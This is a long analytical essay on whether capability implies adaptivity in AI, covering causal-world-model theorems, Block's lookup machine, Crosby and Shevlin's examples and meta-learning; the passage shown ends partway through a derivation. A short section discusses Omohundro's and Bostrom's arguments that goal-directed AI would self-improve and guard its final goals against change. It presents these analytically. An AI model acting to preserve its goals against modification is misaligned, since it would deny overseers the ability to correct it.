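Learning ability can depend on context. Barack and Jaegle compare Fred, a Stone Age master toolmaker, with George, who makes far better tools in the year 3000 by pushing buttons. It seems fairer to imagine both growing up in George's world, where one might expect Fred to outdo George. But Fred became a master partly because his family could get him an apprenticeship, he could submit to authority for years, and he had fine control of his hands. Those advantages might not help him much in an automated city.

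Barack and Jaegle conclude that the intelligence of different agents cannot be placed on a single scale, and that "general" intelligence makes no sense without some qualification. The qualification need not be very restrictive. One could imagine both men growing up in twenty different societies and ask in how many Fred would learn faster. The answer would depend on which societies were chosen, but we would still learn something about Fred.

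### Whose adaptation is it?

Suppose Manhattan's bus routes change every month, and Notto's daughter rewrites his notebook each time. Notto keeps reaching the museum, but his daughter does the adapting.

Boris Kriuk built a definition around this distinction in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, published in May 2026. He calls a system narrow if people have to change it whenever new circumstances require new behaviour, no matter how many tasks it can do. He wants to count the work of engineers who notice that a program's accuracy is dropping, adjust its settings and retrain it every few months, even though the program may seem to run by itself for years.

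By his definition, a system has "Artificial Adaptive Intelligence" if it meets three conditions for a substantial share of the decisions that govern its behaviour. It must make the decisions itself, based on the task and its context. It must be able to revise them when circumstances change, without a person retraining it. And its new decisions must not destroy its competence at earlier tasks. Cart B meets the first condition when it chooses a detour, and the second if it returns to the main corridor once the partition is gone. It would fail the third if it had meanwhile forgotten how to collect trays from the kitchen.

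The third condition goes beyond what people usually mean by adapting. An emigrant who becomes fluent in a new language while losing some of the old one has still adapted. Kriuk argues that we cannot trust a system to carry its abilities forward if it loses them whenever it learns. That is a good reason to want a product to meet the condition, especially if the old circumstances are likely to return. Kriuk also accepts that adaptivity is always relative to a range of tasks, so anyone using his definition must still choose that range.

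Kriuk also proposes an index that multiplies a system's performance, relative to a hand-tuned specialist, by the share of the specialist's settings that people no longer have to choose. If the specialist needs 50 settings and the system needs 5 and performs 95% as well, the index is 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.855. But a huge fixed table of answers that needed no settings and matched the specialist would score a perfect 1, although Kriuk says elsewhere that such a system is merely pretrained. The index also counts all settings equally, even though one setting, such as which data to train on, can involve more human work than the other 49 together. Kriuk gives another version that weights settings by importance, but then someone has to choose the weights.

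He classifies most large pretrained models as narrow, partly because people have to write prompts for them. This seems right when a user tries ten wordings before one works, since the user is then doing much of the adapting. But needing a user to explain what she wants doesn't seem to make a model narrow, just as needing a manager to explain the job doesn't make a new employee unadaptable.

A similar distinction applies to retraining. Suppose the hospital starts sending medicines by cart, and Cart B does badly until its maker retrains it. If an engineer only pressed a button and the learning algorithm worked through the cart's own records as usual, the cart and its algorithm deserve nearly all the credit, because a timer could have pressed the button. If engineers instead worked out why the deliveries were failing, collected examples from other hospitals and adjusted the rewards until the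 problem went away, the algorithm still did some of the learning, but the engineers supplied most of what was specific to the new demand.

People always contribute something, because a learner needs assumptions that its data cannot provide. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that many standard methods require the user to choose these assumptions for each application by specifying which hypotheses to consider. A user who chooses well has done part of the adapting.

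If developers retrain a model for each new demand, its successive versions are evidence of how well a larger system, which includes the developers, adapts. That may be enough for a customer who only wants the service to keep working, but it doesn't show how the model would cope with a new demand if nobody were there to retrain it.

Developers can also do the adapting without intending to. Xu and Ren (2022), in *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI*, call this "the trap of developers' experience". Developers who test and debug an agent on a problem come to understand the problem, and their understanding influences the next version. Keeping the test problems secret is not a lasting solution, because developers need to study failures to fix them. Xu and Ren propose generating artificial worlds with randomly chosen laws of cause and effect, some of which change over time. After a test, developers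 could examine that world without learning the solutions for the next. The proposal is only a conceptual design, and it again raises the question of what range of tasks should count. Success in the generated worlds would predict success in the actual world only if the two were alike in the ways that matter for learning. Xu and Ren require this similarity but do not show how to verify it.

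## The argument that capability brings adaptivity with it

If no agent can do well in enough different situations without adapting, then any agent that meets the standard of capability will also be adaptive, and the choice between the two criteria matters much less. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A capable agent succeeds in many environments.
2. The agent cannot tell beforehand which of them it is in.
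3. The best action differs from one environment to another.
4. The agent's experience carries information about which environment it is in, early enough and clearly enough to change what it should do.
5. So the policy with the best overall score responds to experience.

Each premise has opponents. People who measure capability at a single job don't require success in many environments. Deep Blue only had to play chess, and an employer with a separate program for each of a thousand jobs doesn't need any one of them to cope with variety. Some people deny that the agent has to start out ignorant, because engineers can prepare it. If they load a list of closed corridors into a hospital cart every morning, the cart has nothing to find out. Others think one cautious policy is good enough everywhere, such as always taking a slow outdoor path that never closes. Finally, the no free lunch theorem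 describes worlds where every continuation is equally likely, so experience carries no information about what comes next.

In *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, an AGI safety non-profit, defined intelligence as an agent's capacity to use resources efficiently to achieve what it prefers. He said that this covered both systems like AIXI and systems that work under Wang's assumption of insufficient knowledge and resources. Wang replied that AIXI is not intelligent, because it doesn't obey that assumption. AIXI responds to experience as well as any agent could, so Wang can accept the whole argument that capability brings adaptivity and still deny that the agent it describes has to be intelligent.

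The conclusion is also weaker than the claim that capable agents are adaptive. A policy can respond to experience by following an instruction that a designer wrote for that case, whereas adaptivity means coping with circumstances that nothing prepared the agent for. To show that capable agents are adaptive, the argument needs environments that are too numerous or too strange for anyone to prepare a response to each. For example, a building with 40 doors, each open or shut, has more than a trillion possible arrangements. No engineer could store a route for every one, but a cart that tries another route whenever one fails will cope with most of them. The engineer foresaw that doors would shut, but nobody prepared the cart for the particular arrangement it meets.

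### Two levers

Suppose an agent has two levers and T pulls. One lever gives a reward of 1 on every pull, and the other never gives a reward. The left lever is the rewarding one with probability p ≥ 0.5.

An agent that always pulls left earns pT on average, which is the most that any agent can earn without responding to experience. Another agent pulls left once, stays with it if it pays, and switches for good if it doesn't. This agent earns T if left is the payer and T − 1 if right is, for an average of T − (1 − p). The gain from adapting is therefore

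$$[T - (1 - p)] - pT = (T - 1)(1 - p)$$

| Probability that left pays | Pulls | Always left | Switch after a failure | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 9.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 9.9 | 9.99 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 1,000 | 990 | 999.99 | 9.99 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

If the agent gets only one pull, it learns the result too late to use it. If p is 0.99, the agent already knows almost everything it needs, so it gains little from experience unless it stays in the room for a long time.

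Adapting may also require resources, such as memory to record what happened or time to think about it. If using them lowers the agent's reward by 1 unit and p is 0.99, adapting is worthwhile only if the agent has at least 102 pulls. With fewer pulls, an agent that doesn't adapt is more capable. A measure of capability that gives most of its weight to a few environments has the same effect as a high p. Legg and Hutter's formula does this when one environment is much simpler than the others.

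Responding to experience can even lower the score. Suppose someone chooses the paying lever afresh before every pull, with a 0.9 probability of choosing the left one, so that the last result carries no information about the next. An agent that always pulls left earns an average of 0.9 per pull. An agent that switches after every failure averages 0.82 in the long run, because it spends a tenth of its pulls on the lever that is less likely to pay.

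### Three meanings of "follows"

The claim that adaptivity follows from capability may mean that a high score logically requires adaptivity. When p is 0.5 and T is 10, no agent that ignores its experience can average more than 5, so an agent that averages 6 must be responding to experience, regardless of who built it or how it works inside. Whether a high score requires adaptivity depends heavily on how high the score is, because when p is 0.99, an agent can average 99% of the possible reward without responding to anything.

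A different claim is that selection or training favours adaptivity. If a process keeps the agents that score best, adaptive ones should become more common, provided that some candidates are adaptive and that the difference affects their scores. When p is 0.99, the two agents get different scores in only one room in a hundred. A trainer who compares them in 50 rooms has a 61% chance of seeing no difference. Whether training produces networks that learn to learn therefore depends partly on the range of tasks in the training.

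The third possible meaning is that the agent sees that learning would serve its goals. The agent that switches levers doesn't need to see this, since it may just follow a rule. And a tourist may see that learning Japanese would help and still not manage it.

### Learning as a means to other goals

Omohundro (2009) gives the best-known version of this last claim in *AGI-08 Talk*, a conference transcript. He considers any system that chooses the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever that goal is. If such a system can change its own software, it can make itself learn faster and perform better from then on. His example is a chess robot, which has as much reason to improve itself as a system with grander aims. In the paper behind the talk, Omohundro (2008) added that systems without good models of themselves would have a strong reason to develop them through learning and study.

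Muehlhauser referred Wang to a fuller argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom reasons that many kinds of agent will have a reason to improve their thinking, because better thinking leads to better decisions, which make an agent more likely to achieve its final goals. He allows for exceptions, since an agent with reliable advice may have little use for knowledge of its own, and improvement takes time and effort that the agent could spend on something else.

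The exception for advice can be calculated in the lever room. With p at 0.5 and ten pulls, telling an agent which lever gives the reward raises its expected reward by 5 if it would otherwise always pull left. The same advice adds only 0.5 for an agent that can switch, because it would have found the right lever after one pull anyway. But if the advice is free, the ability to switch adds nothing.

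The less time an agent has left, the less likely self-improvement is to be worth the effort. Suppose a cart that delivers 90 trays a day can spend one day improving its route-finding and deliver 92 a day afterwards. At two extra trays a day, it takes 45 days to make up for the 90 it didn't deliver. The cart should make the change if it has years of service ahead, but not if its hospital closes next month. Omohundro says that an improvement makes performance better "forever", which assumes a long future in which the system keeps meeting the kind of problem it has become better at solving.

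The argument also assumes that the agent can predict the effects of changing itself. Deep Blue might have benefited from learning from its games, but it had no way to rewrite its own program. An agent that can study itself, foresee what a change would do and carry it out already has much of the adaptivity that the argument is meant to explain. So the argument better explains why a somewhat adaptive agent would become more adaptive than why a capable agent would be adaptive in the first place.

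An agent also has a reason not to change everything about itself. Omohundro warned that a subtle change to a system's goals could make it behave very badly, by its present standards, throughout its future. Muehlhauser agreed with Wang that an AGI's instrumental goals, the ones it pursues as means, would change with experience, but expected it to protect its final goals. Wang doubted that it could, because he thought an adaptive system derives new goals from its beliefs, and these need not follow logically from the goals it started with. If Wang is right, an agent that improves its ability to learn takes a risk, because it can't be sure that its later self will use that ability for the same ends. If Muehlhauser is right, the argument supports adaptivity only in how an agent pursues its final goals.

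### Coping with changes requires a causal model

Omohundro's argument depends on what the agent understands about itself. Mathematicians and computer scientists have also tried to show what any successful agent must contain, whether or not it understands anything. An early attempt was the "good regulator" theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970. The theorem allows for a controller that does the same thing in every situation, such as an agent that always pulls left, so it doesn't show that every good controller of a system must have a model of that system, as people often think.

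Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved something much closer to the popular reading. A causal model describes which features of an environment influence which others, and how strongly, so one can calculate the effect of changing one of them. An agent's regret is how far it falls short of the best possible policy. They showed that if an agent has low regret under a large enough set of changes to its environment, one can work out an approximate causal model of the environment from the agent's choices alone. If the agent has no regret, the model is exact, and when regret is small, the model's errors grow in proportion to it.

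The theorem has several assumptions. The agent must do well under every change that fixes one or more features or transforms their values independently of the other features, and under every random mixture of such changes. No single policy can be best for every version of the environment, a form of the premise that the best action differs. The agent's decision may affect its reward but not the environment, just as a diagnosis doesn't alter the disease. The proof also excludes a small class of finely balanced environments in which some feature never affects the best choice. Finally, the agent must know which change has taken place.

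The proof treats the agent as an oracle. Suppose a cart must choose between a corridor and a bridge. The corridor is worth 1 if clear and 0 if crowded, and the bridge is always worth 0.5. Observers know these values but want to find out how the lift affects crowding. In fact, the corridor is crowded 80% of the time when the lift is off.

The observers tell the cart that someone will turn off the lift with probability q and will otherwise clear the corridor. The corridor is then worth 1 − 0.8q on average. A perfect cart takes the corridor when q is low and the bridge when q is high, changing routes at q = 0.625, where both are worth 0.5. Observers who see it change there can divide 0.5 by 0.625 to recover the figure of 80%. Similar questions about what happens when the lift is on might give them 30%. They then know that the lift influences crowding, and by how much, without looking at the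 lift, the corridor or the inside of the cart.

Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to work out a good policy for any such change. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. The doctor can't make random decisions and wait to see who recovers, so to make good decisions from the start, the doctor needs to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

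"Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models" states that such an agent "must have learned" a causal model. The proof shows that the agent's policy contains the information in that model, but not how the information got there. If an engineer had worked out the right response to every change and stored the responses in the cart, the observers would recover the same figures. The theorem therefore doesn't distinguish an agent that learned its model from one that was given it.

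### Pursuing many goals requires a world model

A companion theorem varies the goals instead of the environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered agents that can follow instructions such as "clean the kitchen, then the living room, and then return to the charger". The number of steps in the longest such sequence is the depth of the goal, n. The agent must succeed at every goal up to that depth with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. From its choices, one can then estimate the probability P that a given action in a given situation will have a given result, with an error of at most

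$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1 - P)}{(n - 1)(1 - \delta)}}$$

For example, if P is 0.5, δ is 0.1 and the depth n is 101, the estimate is within 0.075 of the truth. At a depth of 10,001, it is within 0.0075. At that depth, the estimate from an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent would still be within about 0.022. Long tasks require accurate knowledge because small errors add up over many steps.

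The proof again relies on giving the agent a choice. Suppose a lift door opens on 70% of attempts. The agent can bet either that the door will open at most r times in ten attempts or that it will open more than r times, and its first action commits it to one bet. When r is 6, "more than 6" wins with a probability of 0.65. When r is 7, "at most 7" wins with a probability of 0.62. A perfect agent therefore switches from "more than r" to "at most r" when r rises from 6 to 7, and from this an observer can infer that the door opens between about 65% and 74% of the time. With 100 attempts, the range is only about one percentage point wide.

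Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent whose goals extend only to the next step doesn't need such a model. To open a door immediately, the agent only has to pick the action most likely to open it, without estimating how likely that is.

They tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the assumptions. But the model recovered from the agents' choices was fairly accurate on average, and it became more accurate as the agents got better at long tasks.

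This result shows less about adaptivity than it may seem to. The environment's probabilities never change, the agent observes everything relevant, and it can do all its learning before the test. It needs no information about which environment it is in, because there is only one. Richens and colleagues note that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. An agent can plan perfectly in a hospital where the probabilities stay fixed if it knows that the lift tends to be off when the corridor is crowded. But it can't predict what will happen when someone switches off the lift unless it knows which of the two causes the other.

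Later work removed some of the restrictions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the 2025 theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments that the agent only partly observes. An agent that randomizes still needs a model, but its choices reveal a less accurate one. In 2025, Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the 2024 theorem to series of decisions in which the agent's actions affect the environment, according to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026).

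### Agents that must find out where they are

Yamin and colleagues point out that in all this work the agent knows which task or environment it faces. They studied agents that have only their own history to go by. The argument requires such agents because its premise is that the agent can't tell beforehand which task or environment it faces.

Suppose a cart passes a notice in the kitchen about closed corridors and later comes to a junction that looks the same every day. It should turn left on some days and right on others. Yamin and colleagues proved that an agent that does nearly as well as possible on both kinds of day must have different memories of them when it reaches the junction, because nothing it observes there shows which way to turn.

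The theorem requires that every nearly optimal policy has a reasonable chance of passing through the junction, and that no turn is good enough on both kinds of day, because otherwise the agent could forget the notice. The agent's shortfall from the best possible result must also be less than half the loss from a wrong turn. Suppose a wrong turn loses 10 units and all good routes pass the junction early. An agent that falls short by at most 1 unit on each kind of day can turn the wrong way at most a tenth of the time. Its memories on the two kinds of day must then differ by at least 0.8, on a scale from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap. If it falls short by 5 units, the guarantee no longer holds, because an agent that turned at random would do just as well.

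Yamin and colleagues compare the agent with one that knows from the start which version of the environment it is in. Their theorem covers cases in which finding out the version lowers the score only a little compared with the mistake it prevents. It does not cover the lever room, where the wasted first pull lowers the score as much as a wrong pull later, so there we have to compare the scores directly, as above.

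In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) reached a similar conclusion for agents that do well on average but may fail badly at some tasks. He considered bets on what will happen next. Suppose two histories end in the same observation, but the bet that wins 90% of the time after one of them loses 90% of the time after the other. An agent whose memory doesn't distinguish the histories must bet the same way after both. It will win half the time on average when it could have won 90% of the time, a loss of 44% of the available success. If a tenth of the test consists of such cases, the agent's average loss over the whole test is at least 4.4%. A tester who measures a smaller loss can conclude that the agent's memory distinguishes at least some of these histories.

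The same reasoning applies to shifts between regimes, such as weekdays and weekends. If the right bet reverses when the regime changes, a successful agent has to keep track of the regime. Nayebi stresses that this depends on the test, because no theorem can show that an agent must remember a distinction that never affects its score. So adaptivity follows logically from capability only relative to a list of tasks, and every claim about speed of learning is relative to such a list too.

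These theorems show that the agent's memory must carry information from its experience and that its actions must depend on that information, which is much closer to the conclusion of the original argument. But they don't show that the agent can handle anything it hasn't prepared for, because the cart may have practised for years with the same set of notices.

### Why a model is not yet adaptation

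Cart A, which stops at the partition and waits, has a model of the hospital. Its stored map is accurate except for one corridor, and anyone who knew about the partition could use the map to plan a detour. The cart has no way to detect the error and change its plans. Richens and colleagues themselves say their theorem shows that the agent's policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

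When Richens and Everitt call their agents adaptive, they mean only that an agent acts well in a changed environment without further training, once it is told what has changed. They justify this simplification by pointing out that unknown changes are harder. An agent that can cope with a change it wasn't told about could also cope if it were told, by ignoring the message, so it needs a causal model too. This is correct, but it shows only that a causal model is necessary for dealing with unknown changes, not that it is enough.

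*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes one way to supply what is missing. Its planner tracks probabilities for both the current state of the world and any change that may have occurred. A cart with this planner might start the day with a 1% probability that the main corridor is closed. If it hears drilling, which is 50 times as likely when the corridor is closed, the probability rises to about 34%, and an early detour may become the better choice. The model predicts what the cart would hear in each case, but the cart changes its behaviour by comparing those predictions with what it does hear.

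Even this planner needs a range of possible changes to choose from. Richens and Everitt's theorem likewise excludes changes that add a new feature to the environment. If the hospital installs glass doors that the cart's sensors can't detect, the features already in the cart's model can't describe the building, and the cart would have to extend its model before it could work out what had happened. Richens and colleagues expect that in domains too complex to model well in advance, an agent will have to learn partly on the job to succeed at long tasks, and no faster than the environment lets it try things. They draw this conclusion in their discussion and don't prove it, but if they are right, an agent that needs a model in such domains also needs to adapt.

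## Capability without adaptation, and adaptation without capability

An agent that could succeed almost everywhere without adapting would be a serious problem for the argument from capability to adaptivity. Philosophers and AI researchers have described several agents that seem to do this, and others that adapt but have little success.

### A machine that looks up its replies

The most extreme case is a machine that the philosopher Ned Block described in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block was arguing against the view that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. This view grew out of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Many people still find the view natural. According to a passage that a reader quotes on Daily Nous, people would consider an entity profoundly intelligent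 if it answered any question accurately, even if it never moved.

Block imagines a team of programmers who list every conversation that fits into an hour of typing and has one side that always makes sense. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations on the list that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge's next remark, it finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. The programmers might keep the replies consistent by writing what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. A smaller version of the machine stores a tree with one sensible reply to each possible series of remarks from the judge.

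The machine can talk about anything for an hour, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun for that very conversation. Block compares the machine to a man who plays brilliant games against two chess grandmasters at once, but only by copying each one's moves against the other. Block thinks a machine's intelligence would be its own, rather than its makers', if engineers built in general methods of learning and solving problems.

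The lookup machine responds to experience. A judge who mentions her name can ask for it half an hour later and get the right answer. If she teaches the machine a card game she has just invented, it will play badly at first and then improve, provided that Aunt Bertha would. So the machine fits the conclusion of the argument from capability, which was only that the best policy responds to experience. But it is not adaptive, because the programmers prepared a reply for every circumstance it can meet. Even a dynamic test would not reveal this, since the machine's scores would rise from round to round like a learner's. Block's case is therefore also a problem for anyone who treats rising scores as proof of adaptivity.

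### Too large to build

An obvious reply is that nobody could build such a machine. Suppose the judge has only 100 possible remarks at each turn and the conversation lasts 50 turns. There are then 100^50, or 10^100, possible series of remarks, each needing its own reply. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so each atom would have to store about 10^20 replies.

Real conversation has far more possibilities. Block assumes, admittedly arbitrarily, that there are 10^15 meaningful 20-word sentences, which gives 10^1500 possible conversations of 100 sentences. The tree would reduce this to about 10^750, because it branches only at the judge's 50 sentences.

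Block answers that the machine only has to be possible in principle. Equating intelligence with the capacity to reply sensibly is a claim about a concept, so a single conceivable exception refutes it. He also suggests that a variant might be physically possible. The judge could be limited to the 850 words of Basic English. And most people get bored or ramble in a long conversation, so a machine that only had to match them could combine a smaller tree with simple tricks. Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist, a program of about two hundred lines, had already fooled people by picking out words such as "father" and asking what else they brought to mind. But Block concedes that such tricks only delay the point at which the tree becomes too large.

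His answer works against a definition of intelligence, but not against the claim that any agent people could actually build would have to adapt to succeed widely enough. A program of realistic size has to reply to conversations that nobody listed. If one of those conversations contains the rules of a new card game, the program has to adapt by working out a good move from the rules, without a stored answer.

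### Whether limits on memory rescue the definition

A defender of capability could put the limit on resources into the definition. Block considers a version based on a remark by the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who said that the task of intelligence is to avert an exponential explosion of search. Intelligence would then be the capacity to reply sensibly without such an explosion. Block calls this a surrender, because the definition now depends on how the agent produces its replies. He adds that some variant of his machine may qualify if postponing the explosion is enough, and that people may not qualify if an agent must avoid it altogether, since human thinking may also only postpone it.

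Limiting memory is a smaller concession than Block suggests. The limit concerns the agent's internal workings, but it does not require the agent to learn. Someone can take memory use into account and otherwise judge the agent only by its results.

Legg and Hutter cannot use this reply, because they deliberately left resources out of their definition. In their framework, a finite table can come arbitrarily close to the score of any agent, including AIXI. The total reward in each environment is at most 1, so the reward an agent can still expect after cycle n shrinks towards zero as n grows. A table that copies AIXI's choices for n cycles and then acts at random loses at most that remainder. The table is finite if observations and rewards come from finite sets. Legg and Hutter accept that such a table would be intelligent, so their position is consistent, but a high score on their measure does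 not guarantee adaptivity. Chollet's measure avoids this problem because it gives a table of stored answers a score of zero.

One can also resist Block by denying that the machine's behaviour is as good as a person's. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not because of its internal processes. One apparent defect is that the machine cannot discuss this morning's news. Block replies that a castaway who has missed twenty-five years of news can still be intelligent, and that the programmers could update the list from time to time. But then the programmers would be doing the adapting. The castaway can catch up by himself and remember what he has read, whereas the machine starts every conversation from the same list. Block could extend the list to cover a whole series of conversations, which would remove this difference for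 any fixed period but make an already impossibly long list even longer.

Block's argument supports adaptivity less than it may seem to. He also describes a computer that imitates you by calculating the paths of all the particles in your body, and he thinks that this computer would not be intelligent either. Yet it would pick up a new card game exactly as fast as you would, without any programmer having prepared it for that game, so it should count as intelligent by the criterion of adaptivity. Block suspects that intelligence requires a certain richness of processing, perhaps involving abstract principles of learning and problem solving, but he admits that he cannot say much more about it. His argument therefore gives a reason to think that intelligence depends on how behavior is produced, but it does not establish which process is required.

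### Mussels, bees and composers

In *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Crosby and Shevlin use the term "Resilient Idiot" for an organism, such as a nematode worm or a shellfish that stays in one place, that thrives with simple strategies because its goals are simple and its surroundings are stable. Wang agrees that instinct is simpler and more efficient than intelligence in an environment that changes little.

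These animals show that success does not always require learning, but they are not counterexamples to the argument from capability, which is about agents that succeed in many environments. A mussel succeeds in one kind of place and, like the agent that already knows which lever gives the reward, has almost nothing to gain from experience.

Crosby and Shevlin's "Resilient Expert" is a harder case for Wang. It has so much knowledge, and so many alternative ways of solving its problems, that it never runs short of either. Their example is a bee, which finds its way using landmarks and the position of the sun. On overcast days it can use the polarization of light instead, and dedicated groups of neurons track how fast and in which direction it has flown. If one method fails, another usually works. The bee rarely lacks the resources to navigate, but many people would call such an animal intelligent.

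Wang's definition allows for easy tasks, because his assumption of insufficient knowledge and resources applies to a system's overall situation. Crosby and Shevlin anticipate this reply and imagine an expert with plentiful knowledge in every domain. If this expert lived in a small, stable world, Wang would say that it has an excellent instinct. In a world as varied as ours, it would need a stored solution to practically everything and would start to resemble Block's machine.

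The bee is also a less pure example of capability without adaptation than it seems. It can inherit the ability to use landmarks, but it has to learn the location of the particular tree beside its hive. Crosby and Shevlin call the expert's resilience a hard-won achievement, but the expert may not have acquired its knowledge by learning. An expert that built up its own knowledge has shown that it can adapt, even if it no longer needs to, like the doctor who recognizes measles at a glance. If evolution or a team of engineers supplied the knowledge, the expert's success is little evidence of its own ability to learn.

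The "Fragile Genius" has the opposite problem. Crosby and Shevlin imagine a composer who writes dazzling symphonies but cannot reliably feed or dress himself, or even get the materials he needs to compose. He depends on other people and copes badly with shortages and surprises. They add that most of us are Fragile Geniuses, since without our culture and technology we would struggle to find food, build a shelter or treat an injury.

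This case shows that someone can be highly intelligent without adapting well to life in general, but the composer still adapts when he writes music. He works with insufficient knowledge and resources, because nobody has a procedure that produces the next great symphony. He has to try things, judge the results and stop when his time runs out. His adaptivity is narrow, just as Deep Blue's capability was narrow. Failing to light a fire on the first night in a forest shows that the rest of us lack a skill, but it would take a few months there to show whether we could learn it.

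### Adding success to the definition

Crosby and Shevlin conclude that Wang should give task complexity and the ability to solve tasks a larger role in his definition, while keeping uncertainty and insufficiency as the unifying theme. They think this would bring the definition closer to the way people talk about animals and experts. It would also suit researchers in deep reinforcement learning, who train networks by rewarding success. Some aim to build systems that keep learning for as long as they run, but they still need tasks with clear conditions of success to measure progress.

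In 2022, Wang published what is in effect an answer to Crosby and Shevlin, although it does not mention them. He calls problem-solving ability "skill" or "expertise" and reserves "intelligence" for the ability to learn, so by his standard a Resilient Expert is only an expert. He also wrote that different versions of NARS might divide their resources differently and so adapt well in different domains. He regarded these as differences of "personality" between systems of roughly equal intelligence. The composer, who gives nearly all his attention to music, could be a human example.

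This answer is consistent, but it still conflicts with ordinary usage, which was Crosby and Shevlin's complaint. People call the composer intelligent because of his symphonies, not only because of how he learned to write them.

Crosby and Shevlin's proposal has a difficulty too, because they do not specify how to combine success with adaptivity. Suppose a tester rates both from 0 to 1. Block's machine gets 1 for success and 0 for adaptivity, and a moderately good learner gets 0.5 for each. If the tester averages the ratings, both get 0.5, so stored answers can fully make up for an inability to learn. If the tester multiplies the ratings, the machine gets 0 and the learner gets 0.25. But then a Resilient Expert that never adapts also gets 0, although Crosby and Shevlin wanted to include it.

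### Learners that fail

A newly started learner is the simplest case of adaptivity without capability. Wang says that NARS begins with few skills, so it may fail at every task on its first day. This shows that an adaptive agent need not already be capable, but a defender of capability can reply that the test was too short. Legg and Hutter's score covers an agent's whole future, so it includes whatever the agent will learn. Also, nobody can tell a promising learner from a broken one by watching it on the first day, because the difference is that the promising one will succeed later.

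Some learners would not succeed in any realistic amount of time. Suppose a lift has a panel of 40 switches, and only one combination starts it. A robot that tries a new combination every minute, and remembers which ones failed, is certain to find the right one eventually, but trying them all would take about two million years. The robot needs an impossible amount of time, just as Block's machine needs an impossible amount of memory. Anyone who rejects the machine as a real example of capability because it could never exist should also reject what the robot could learn in two million years as grounds for calling it adaptive.

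Learning can also make an agent worse, though Wang would still call it adaptation. Suppose repairs to a hospital's two lifts have always taken weeks, so a cart learns to use whichever lift worked the day before. Then the hospital starts closing one lift each day for cleaning, alternating between the two. The cart now chooses the closed lift every day and always fails. A cart that never learns and always takes the east lift succeeds every other day.

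A better learner would soon notice the alternation, but for any fixed rule that chooses a lift from past experience, some sequence of closures will make the cart choose the closed lift every day. In that sequence, one of the two lifts is open at least half the time, so a cart that always uses that lift does better. This refutes the claim that adapting always raises an agent's score. The claim in the argument from capability is weaker. It concerns an agent's overall score across a range of environments, which such a sequence lowers only slightly if it is rare.

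The thermostat is supposed to show that adaptivity is too broad a criterion for intelligence, since it adjusts the heating to the temperature and nobody considers it intelligent. Wang excludes it because experience does not change how it responds. A device that measured how long the house takes to warm up, and started earlier in cold weather, would be a simple learner.

The plain thermostat is still an awkward case for the argument from capability. It copes with an open window, a broken door or thirty guests, although its makers never listed these events, because they all affect the same reading and the right response to that reading stays the same. Endlessly varied circumstances therefore make learning necessary only if the right response to what the agent observes also varies. If an electrician swaps two wires so that the switch starts the cooling instead of the heating, the thermostat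 will go on cooling a cold room, while a learner could discover that the switch's effect has reversed.

### Which versions survive

It is still coherent to define intelligence as success in all possible environments, with unlimited memory. But anyone who adopts this definition must count Block's machine as intelligent and cannot infer adaptivity from a high score. That inference holds only for agents of realistic size that succeed at tasks too varied for anyone to prepare responses in advance, in environments where the same observation calls for different actions at different times.

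Adaptivity must mean more than responding to circumstances, because thermostats do that. Wang defines it as an attempt that past experience supports, which excludes thermostats and is useful for describing how an agent works. But a hospital can't use this definition to judge whether its trays will arrive. For that purpose, adaptivity has to mean becoming good at tasks that nothing prepared the agent for, within a stated range and with limited time and memory.

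The versions of capability and adaptivity that meet these conditions will often pick out the same agents, but they can rank them differently. Suppose one cart starts with 900 stored routes and learns one more each week, while another starts with none and learns ten a week. The second cart is the better learner from the start, but the first will know more routes for almost two years.

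## How training for performance produces systems that adapt

One argument linking capability to adaptivity is that training for performance on varied tasks tends to produce agents that learn. Meta-learning, or learning to learn, tests this claim because the trainers supply tasks and scores but no rule for learning during use.

Meta-learning has two loops. In the outer loop, a training algorithm gives a network many tasks and adjusts its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its units influence one another, to improve its average score. In the inner loop, the network works on one task with its weights fixed, and only its memory changes. If the tasks differ in ways the network can't detect at the start, a network that uses its memory to identify the current task will score better than one that doesn't. After training on enough tasks, the network keeps learning within each new task even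 after the outer loop stops.

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) worked out the theory behind this in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*. They pointed out that an agent trained in a single maze learns the way through it, while one trained in many mazes learns how to explore a new one.

### A coin of unknown bias

Suppose a trainer has a huge supply of bent coins. Each has its own probability of landing heads, and all probabilities from 0 to 1 are equally common. For each coin, a network predicts every toss from the tosses before it. Before the first toss, the best estimate of the probability of heads is 1/2. After heads, heads, tails, heads, it is 2/3.

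Counting shows why. With such a supply of coins, every number of heads from 0 to 5 is equally likely in five tosses, so 60,000 runs will include about 10,000 with four heads and 10,000 with three. Four heads can come in five different orders, so the opening above continues with heads about 2,000 times. Three heads can come in ten orders, so it continues with tails about 1,000 times. Heads therefore follows in two cases out of three. After h heads in n tosses, the general rule is

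$$P(\text{heads next}) = \frac{h + 1}{n + 2}$$

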